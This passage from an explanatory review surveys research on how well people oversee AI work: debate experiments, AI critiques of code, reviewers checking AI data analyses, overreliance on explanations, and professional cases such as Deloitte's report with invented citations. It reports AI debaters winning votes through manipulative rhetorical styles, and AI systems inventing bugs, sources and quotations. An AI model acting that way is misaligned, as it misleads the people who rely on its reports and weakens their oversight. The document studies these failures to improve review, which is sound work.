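Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer and got 73% right, about the same as those who had seen it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the top two scores suggest some good researchers may do worse if they see the AI's answer first.

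### What the judge does not know

Debate can help most when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. As Carro and colleagues recount, early experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 deliberately let the debaters read a text that the human judges could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Each debater had a reason to reveal the passages that its opponent left out, so the judge learned more about the text. Short debates in 2022, in which the judge did not have the full text either, had not helped people answer difficult reading questions.

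The difference in knowledge may also explain the mixed results for AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, most of the larger models already had the relevant knowledge and answered correctly around 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It had less knowledge, so it should have had more to gain, but it may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

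A judge who can look things up may need evidence more than arguments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. They could search the web, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The researchers focused on 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly.

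| What the checkers saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from sources | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Seeing only the quotations also helped when the AI was right, and did no harm when it was wrong.

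Another group saw two complete AI analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They did no better than people who had no help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored both analyses. Presenting both sides therefore prevented the AI from misleading people, but also stopped them from benefiting when it was right. The two AIs did not reply to each other, so a longer debate might have helped more.

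As the checkers gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer improved their judgments of the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full analysis with its confidence made them less accurate. A team that tests a procedure on new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have experience.

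### Compared with what?

Whether an experiment finds a benefit also depends on what the comparison group received. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, with an explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong.

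This seems to contradict the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which hearing both sides helped when the model was wrong, but the two studies made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues compared their participants with people who had no AI, so any useful information from the AI counted as a benefit. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, both groups could talk to the AI, and the arguments mainly made participants less likely to agree with it.

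When the AI is good, accepting its answer is the hardest baseline to beat. People given two answers reached 38.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 37.7% GPT-5-mini scored alone. A manager who already has the AI's answer gains little from spending several minutes per question on a review that ends with about the same accuracy.

People can improve on an AI without being good at finding faults in its arguments. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the AI doesn't,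 but it doesn't help them spot a flawed argument on an unfamiliar subject.

People and AI can also divide the work. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of several people, who had the quotations to help them. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right, and a similar division of work raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

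### When style sways the verdict

A debater can also win votes through presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with AI debates about detective stories. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four rhetorical styles, such as heavy use of jargon, and left the other side's unchanged. The style favoured the culprit's accuser in some versions and the opponent in others. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the original story, and decided who was guilty.

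Judges were 8.6 percentage points more likely to side with a debater who used one of these styles than with the same debater speaking plainly, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study cannot show which of them work.

The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an ordinary attempt at persuasion. Before the experiment, six AI judges read each rewritten debate. The researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the altered style and none moved away, and sent the others back for rewriting. The result shows that texts chosen for their influence on AI judges can also influence people. No group judged the cases without a debate, so the study doesn't show whether debate as a whole helped or harmed people's judgement.

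Noticing manipulation may make people somewhat less likely to be swayed by it. People who correctly identified the manipulative side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified it, and they did so after voting, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each of the four stories had a fixed order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the culprits may simply have been easier to identify in one pair. Swapping the order within each story would separate the two explanations. A team that uses debate can easily do this by showing half of its reviewers each order.

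### Combining several judges

A vote among several people can reduce the influence of one person's mistake. Carro and colleagues sorted judgments they had already collected into 72 groups, each with the judgments of three people who had read the same debate, and counted the votes in two ways. In a simple majority vote, each person counts equally, while in a weighted vote, each person's choice counts in proportion to their stated confidence. One person who is 90% confident can therefore outvote two who are 40% and 30% confident in a weighted vote.

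| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The weighted vote performed best of any procedure in the study, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72. The debate improved both methods' results equally. The people in these groups never met, so their errors were more independent than those of colleagues who discuss a case before voting.

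After a debate, people's confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74.0% of the time. A team could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the others for further review. It should not do this after a one-sided consultation, which raised confidence without improving accuracy.

Discussing the debate did not make people more accurate. In another part of the experiment, 127 people read a debate, chose an answer and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Having reviewers answer separately would have been quicker and just as accurate.

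### Written critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues gave people AI-written critiques of text summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that these people found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than they did without help.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried this at OpenAI with computer code, which is harder to review. They trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They wrote much more complete reviews with the AI's critique than without it.

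However, the reviews were no more complete than the AI's own critiques. The reviewers often kept or deleted the AI's comments, but less often added new ones. They helped mainly by removing false alarms. The AI invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did, and the combined reviews fell in between. So a critique can widen a reviewer's search, but a reviewer who starts from the AI's list may not look far beyond it.

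The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had already rated as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed both the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated answers from the same flawless group without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

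Newer AI critics also find many flaws and invent some. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of research papers. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws on a combined list, while human reviews found 31%. About 3.6% of the flaws this AI reviewer reported were invented, compared with 16.2% for another AI reviewer. Both figures are probably too low because the check for invented flaws was lenient. The study tested the AI reviewers alone, so it doesn't show how often a human editor would accept an invented flaw.

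Most experiments on debate and critique measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers have paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found the real error. Suppose a critic tells the manager that the packaging analysis is unreliable because 300 orders are too few. The manager correctly rejects the claim that returns fell, but the real error is that the analysis included orders that customers could still return. If the company collects data on more orders and includes such orders again, the new analysis will repeat the error.

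## What do people look at when they review AI-assisted analysis?

People who review an AI's data analysis usually begin by reading what the AI did. Many turn to the data only after something looks wrong. An explanation makes them accept more of the AI's right answers and, in some experiments, slightly more of its wrong ones. Links to sources and visible contradictions help people reject wrong answers. Checking takes time, and where AI has multiplied the work to review, reviewers comment on less of it.

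### Watching analysts check an AI's work

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company review AI-written analyses, including the one of the November returns. The group included software engineers, programme managers and a finance manager. Thirteen could write at most simple programs.

The researchers built the tasks from real mistakes by AI assistants. They ran 660 questions written by data scientists through GPT-4, picked 50 of the more complex ones it had failed, and gave those to Code Interpreter, which got 22 wrong. The ten main tasks included eight flawed analyses and two correct ones.

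In each one-hour session, the reviewer imagined that an intern had asked an AI assistant a question and was unsure of the answer. The screen showed the assistant's explanation and code, the original data, and a table for each intermediate stage. Reviewers also had a detailed description of the analysis's purpose, so they could compare the answer with what the company wanted to know. They could not ask the assistant anything. They thought aloud, and the researchers labelled the stages of 52 reviews, 39 of which were of flawed analyses.

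Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of reviewing. The reviewer asks what the AI did in a *procedure-oriented* review and whether the data makes sense in a *data-oriented* one. Someone who opens a table only to see whether a filter worked is still doing a procedure-oriented review.

Reviewers started with the procedure in 41 of the 52 reviews. On the 31 occasions when they noticed a possible problem and kept investigating, they examined the data next 17 times and the procedure 14 times.

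The study gives no overall rate of errors caught, but its appendix lists the stages of every review. Counting them gives the following:

| Reviews | Number | Reviewer noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| All flawed analyses | 39 | 28 |
| Flawed, reviewer started with the procedure | 31 | 24 |
| Flawed, reviewer started with the data | 8 | 4 |
| Correct analyses | 13 | 6 |

These figures are not detection rates, because a reviewer may have noticed something other than the real error, as the six suspicions about correct analyses suggest, or may have recognised the error only when giving a verdict. Eight data-first reviews are also too few to show which starting point is better. Still, in 11 of the 39 reviews of flawed analyses, the researchers recorded no moment when anything looked wrong to the reviewer, even though reviewers had just seen an AI error in the tutorial and could take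 their time.

### Two errors and what exposed them

In one task, the assistant had to find the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue, but it missed those listed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". Its procedure of finding the Nivea products, sorting them by rating and taking the first five sounds right. A data scientist found the omission by looking through the tables, where both brand names appear. A software engineer who suspected the omission filtered the original data by brand and checked individual products.

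Another task asked which city had the most incoming flights, and how many each airline had there with one week left until departure. The assistant applied its filters in the wrong order, which could change the answer because the busiest city overall may not be the busiest in the data for that week. Two reviewers noticed the mistake in the written explanation.

In the flight analysis, the assistant also counted each table row as a flight, although several rows could describe the same one. One reviewer thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and went back to the procedure to find out why. Another checked the final table to confirm that the assistant had not grouped the rows by flight.

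In these examples, the missing products were visible in the data, and the wrong order of steps was visible in the procedure. But looking at the data doesn't help much if the reviewer learns from the AI what to expect there. Four people reviewed the November returns, and two of them noticed a possible problem. One of the others, a programme manager used to very large datasets, went through the original orders by hand but relied on the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The manager saw that it matched and accepted the answer of 5.

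A data analyst avoided this trap in a task about air fares by working out the necessary steps independently and comparing them with the assistant's procedure. The analyst found that the assistant had never calculated an average.

Reviewers also found errors faster when the assistant stated its assumptions. In a task on hotel rankings, the assistant wrote that it assumed the "2021" column held each hotel's rank in that year. The column was only a marker, and two reviewers caught the misreading from that note. The assistant stated its assumptions only some of the time, and the researchers did not control when, so the tasks with stated assumptions may simply have been easier.

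### How much does coding skill matter?

Reviewers could check the assistant's Python code without knowing Python if they understood operations such as filtering, grouping and merging tables. A strategist with no Python experience planned one analysis in SQL, a database language, and compared the plan with the assistant's explanation and comments. Others who could not follow the code felt less sure of their verdicts. Two of them preferred the written explanation, which is easier to read but may leave out things the code does.

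Programmers tended to go to the code first, but this did not clearly make them better at noticing problems. According to the appendix, the nine reviewers who were very comfortable with coding noticed a possible problem in 14 of their 18 reviews of flawed analyses. The other reviewers did so in 14 of 21, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The assistants in this study date from 2023, and reviewers have since begun using AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Most (89%) also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.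 A procedure-first review can therefore now begin with one AI's account of another AI's work, and that account may repeat any misreading of the task in the original work.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's conclusion when it is wrong. An explanation could reduce overreliance by exposing a bad argument, or increase it by making the conclusion sound better supported than it is.

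Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The AI's answers were right half the time.

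| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Showing an explanation along with the sources removed most of that drop in acceptance of wrong answers. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for an AI that cites poor ones.

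*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation, including reasoning traces. The participants, 125 high-school graduates, saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
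|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a reasoning trace, although according to the paper's abstract, traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and arguments for and against lowered it by 7. But each group had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that traces are harmless, or that two-sided explanations reduce overreliance.

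The AI's reasoning and verdict did mislead the fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues. This may be because they could search the web and often reached the right verdict without the AI, which could then persuade them to abandon it. Most of the students with the exam problems had no answer of their own to abandon.

Readers' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the traces 57%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were right. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, but a readable one is no reason to trust the answer more.

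### Which flaws do readers notice?

A missing step is harder to notice than a false one. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted flaws in AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Planted flaw | Readers who reported an error |
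|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

The researchers asked directly about errors, so people reading normally would probably notice fewer. Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that AI models produced without tampering. The Nivea error was an omission, since the explanation never mentioned the products it left out.

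Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report it in the confident version. The wording did not change how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it. Everyone in this study saw some reasoning, so it can't show whether people would have judged better without any.

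Contradictions in an explanation can also keep people from accepting a wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the explanation for the Brazil question gave the answer "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at only about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three were for different questions from the other nine, which may account for part of the gap.

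### Making people think before they accept

If people accept answers because they read passively, a tool could make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Designers call such an interruption a *cognitive forcing function*. Jain and colleagues cite the best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), and work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that an initial decision can reduce overreliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people tended to find the designs that worked best in Buçinca's experiment frustrating or cumbersome.

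Guessing first does not guarantee good judgement. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people guessed first and still did worse than the AI alone. A guess about an unfamiliar subject may give a person little reason to resist a fluent argument.

Ghosh and colleagues instead tested questions about the AI's method. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second predicted what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group got no questions.

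According to the abstract, the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group given those questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only when compared with the what-if group. None of the question groups did significantly better than the control group. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumption questions to lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions (odds ratio 0.45), which conflicts with the unadjusted figures. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

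Other experiments are more encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how much more often people followed an AI's correct suggestions than its incorrect ones. Text explanations didn't significantly widen this gap, but questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect did. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

The timing of an interruption may matter too. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the AI gave arguments against its own suggestion only when a person's trust in it was high. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and improved decision accuracy by 8% to 20%. The benefit was smaller when the AI always gave counter-arguments, and in one setting people did worse than when it gave none. They may have stopped reading the counter-arguments closely once they came to expect them.

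### Marking the doubtful parts

Another approach is to direct the reviewer to the weakest step. Gu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could highlight the parts of an analysis that need checking. Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies tried highlighting uncertain passages or adding expressions of doubt, and that only some versions helped.

A confidence score for the whole answer has had opposite effects in different experiments. In *Engaging with AI*, showing the AI's confidence helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, on sentences the AI got wrong, seeing its verdict with a confidence score significantly harmed people's judgement, while seeing the verdict alone did not. The AI's confidence was low on those sentences, and the researchers had told people how to interpret the score, so even an accurate warning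 may not stop people from following a verdict.

Highlighting can also miss the error. An AI that misreads "items" as units has no reason to mark that step as doubtful, so a reviewer who checks only the marked steps would not catch the mistake. A list of the assumptions behind every step would cover more but take longer to read.

### The cost of checking

Jain and colleagues describe overreliance as often the result of a reasonable trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefits. An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how this can work. Source links were one click away, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When participants opened a link, they were right 60.1% of the time and took 2.11 minutes per question. When they had links but opened none, they were right 49.2% of the time and took 1.08 minutes.

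If opening the links caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took about nine and a half extra minutes. The true figure could be higher, because the people who opened links may have been more careful in general. That time is worth spending if a wrong answer would lead a company to recall a product, but few people would spend it on a trivia question.

The benefit was also larger where the AI was wrong. Accuracy on those questions was 37.0% with clicks and 24.2% without. Where the AI was right, accuracy was 81.7% with clicks and 74.8% without. But reviewers don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so when an AI is reliable, they spend most of their time confirming right answers.

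### When AI doubles the work to review

Reviewers at work also have a queue of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the typical pull request became longer.

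The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
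| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, so these figures don't prove that people read less closely. But reviewers had twice as much to read, in longer pieces, and commented on a smaller share of it.

Reviewers did not give AI-written code lighter treatment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

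The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also did not make unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A large amount of obviously broken code would probably have led to more reversals.

The reversal rate is a much weaker measure of review quality, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes contain a serious defect. At first, reviewers stop five of them, and developers later discover and reverse two of the five that get through. After the workload doubles, reviewers stop only two. Fewer people now know the code well, so developers discover and reverse just two of the eight that get through. There are still two reversals per 100 proposed changes, but undiscovered defects have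 risen from three to six.

These numbers are made up, and it is also possible that the automated reviewers caught everything that people used to catch. He and colleagues could not tell the two cases apart because they had no data on incidents, undiscovered defects or how easy the code would be to maintain. For data analysis, reversals would be an even weaker signal, because a serious bug may crash a program, but a report that lists five returned products instead of two can stay in use for years.

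Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others. Longer pull requests could explain some of that fall, since a reviewer may write as many comments on a 50-line change as on a 500-line one.

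## How do professions organise the checking?

Most professions make a named person responsible for AI-assisted work. That gives the person a reason to check it, but not a method, and reviewers at large firms have missed invented sources. Some procedures are more specific and require independent judgements, an explanation from the author, an organised challenge, or a record that someone else can inspect.

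### Evidence synthesis

Evidence synthesis combines the results of many studies, for example to decide whether a drug works. Reviewers first judge how well researchers conducted and reported each study. In a University of Glasgow project, people make this appraisal first, the AI then makes its own independently, and the team settles the disagreements. This order keeps the AI's verdict from swaying people's appraisals, a problem in some of the fact-checking experiments.

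Comparing the two appraisals is an output check that uses a second opinion in place of a reference answer. Adjudication is process verification if the adjudicator goes back to the study to see which appraisal its text supports. The procedure doesn't catch mistakes that the person and the AI both make. Suppose a trial report states that patients did not know whether they had received the drug, when in fact an obvious side effect revealed it. If both appraisers accept the statement, they will agree, and the appraisal won't go to adjudication.

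*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* measured how well one person could appraise evidence together with AI models from 2024. The human-AI pair deferred some ratings for further review.

| Appraisal tool | What it assesses | Accuracy of person and AI | Ratings deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | How fully a review reports its methods and results | 89% to 96% | 25% to 35% |
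| AMSTAR | How rigorous a review's methods are | 91% to 95% | 27% to 30% |
| PRECIS-2 | How closely a trial resembles ordinary care | 80% to 86% | 71% to 76% |

With PRISMA and AMSTAR, a second human rater would have needed to check at most about a third of the ratings. PRECIS-2 requires more judgement, and the first rater and the AI deferred so many ratings to the second rater that the AI saved little work. The AI models alone did worse than people on these tasks, though newer models may do better.

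### Explaining a proof on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, requires authors to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper for its 2027 conference. It introduced the rule because, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI now makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. In the video, an author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but not to give the talk.

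The video tests whether the author understands the work, and the three approaches to checking do not. Lean can certify a proof that nobody can explain, and an author can give a clear, knowledgeable talk about a proof that contains an error.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid using the video to add a claim, correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. A correct paper could therefore be rejected because its author explains it badly.

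Checking the proof is still up to the reviewers. The STOC call for papers requires proofs that allow readers to verify the main claims fully, but the committee decides how much to read beyond the first twelve pages, so an error on page 40 could go unnoticed. The public list of STOC submissions contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Each of the 99 committee members would have to read about 17 papers, even if only one member read each paper. Outside reviewers share the work, but watching every video once would still take nearly 700 hours.

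Reviewers may use AI to help check proofs, but they must describe in each review how they used it. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini that looked for technical mistakes before submission. This is process verification, and it lets authors fix errors before review.

### A consulting report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte was to compare the code of the framework's computer system with the law and the department's policy. It delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

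On 22 August a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's concerns about the report's references. The enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, listed four works.

| Work cited in the report | Problem described in the enquiry |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford, cited on five pages | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
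| Another 2021 book by Crawford | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | The title is wrong, and the real article is about welfare conditions, not the software design principle it was cited for |

A search would have exposed the two books and the Adams article. The Carney reference is harder to check, because if its title were corrected, a search would find it, but it still wouldn't support the claim.

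In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors arose. After finishing the review, its staff used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to prepare the report for publication. They asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case. They also gave it the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations and format them according to a style guide. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

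Even formatting needs checking, because a model that has to complete a citation may fill a gap with a plausible guess. Deloitte still had the list of sources given to the AI, so a program could have compared it with the list the AI returned and flagged every new title.

Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. According to the September letter, staff reviewed the AI's output in line with the firm's policies. But in the chief executive's apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The difference matters to a firm that wants to avoid the same mistake, because the procedure needs to change if staff followed it, but a better one might not have helped if they skipped it.

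The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse the computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without disclosing that AI had caused them, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Deloitte would refund part of the report's price of about US$290,000, and that the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

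Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a second review. The firm corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, because much of the work concerned computer code. But replacing a reference doesn't show whether an argument depended on it. To find out, someone has to remove the invented source and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim.

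### Who finds the errors

Outsiders have found errors in other consulting reports too. In June 2026 the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In October 2026 internet users found errors in a report on university mergers in Western Australia, according to *Revise and resubmit* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The report had fake references and wrong sums, and the state sought a refund from Deloitte (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

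According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a health report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that a public watchdog later said it could not investigate the firm's use of AI. A client therefore can't count on a regulator to examine such work after delivery.

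These cases don't show how often internal review fails, because errors that reviewers catch before publication rarely make the news. They also involve errors that outsiders can easily prove. For example, a researcher knows which books she has written, and a bank knows whether it uses a certain AI system. A bad inference from real sources is harder to discover, since no particular person can deny it from their own knowledge.

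After the reports about accounting firms, Hom (2026) described three checks for internal auditors in *AI Output*, published on the Institute of Internal Auditors' website. Hom, who was writing in a personal capacity, opens every source the AI cites, asks the AI what it assumed and what it is unsure about, and recalculates any number that will go into a report or decision. Asking about assumptions is the least reliable of these checks, because an AI may not notice that it has misread a question.

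MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, suggests checking the 20% to 30% of citations that support the main argument, then spot-checking the rest. This is a sensible way to divide up close reading, but it can miss invented works. If 3 of a report's 100 references are invented, a reviewer who checks 25 at random has only about a 58% chance of finding at least one of them. Confirming that a work exists is quick, so a firm can do it for every reference and save close reading for those that matter most.

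### What the law requires of lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal claims have a reasonable basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York submitted a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed it had relied on a colleague's research and had not read any of the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said lawyers could use AI but had to ensure that their filings were accurate.

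Professional bodies and other courts have taken a similar approach. In 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised that how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work.

Confirming that a cited case exists is an output check, while reading it to see whether it supports the argument is process verification. No5, a barristers' chambers, points out in an opinion piece that an answer can misinterpret cases or leave out the strongest opposing one, even if every case it cites is real.

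No5 also argues that checking AI output afterwards cannot establish whether the system was justified in taking each step. But a lawyer can judge whether the cases and facts support each step, even if the AI produced the argument by guesswork.

In a court case, the other side also has a reason to look for mistakes. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cited decisions. No opponent checks a letter of advice to a client, so an invented case in it could go unnoticed for longer.

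### Challenge in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts often have to reach a conclusion from incomplete or misleading evidence, with no reference answer to check it against. Two of their established techniques use adversarial challenge. In *devil's advocacy*, a person or team argues against the prevailing view. In *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each one.

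Applied to the analysis of new packaging, the second technique might produce this table:

| Evidence | The packaging reduced returns | Customers have not had time to return recent orders |
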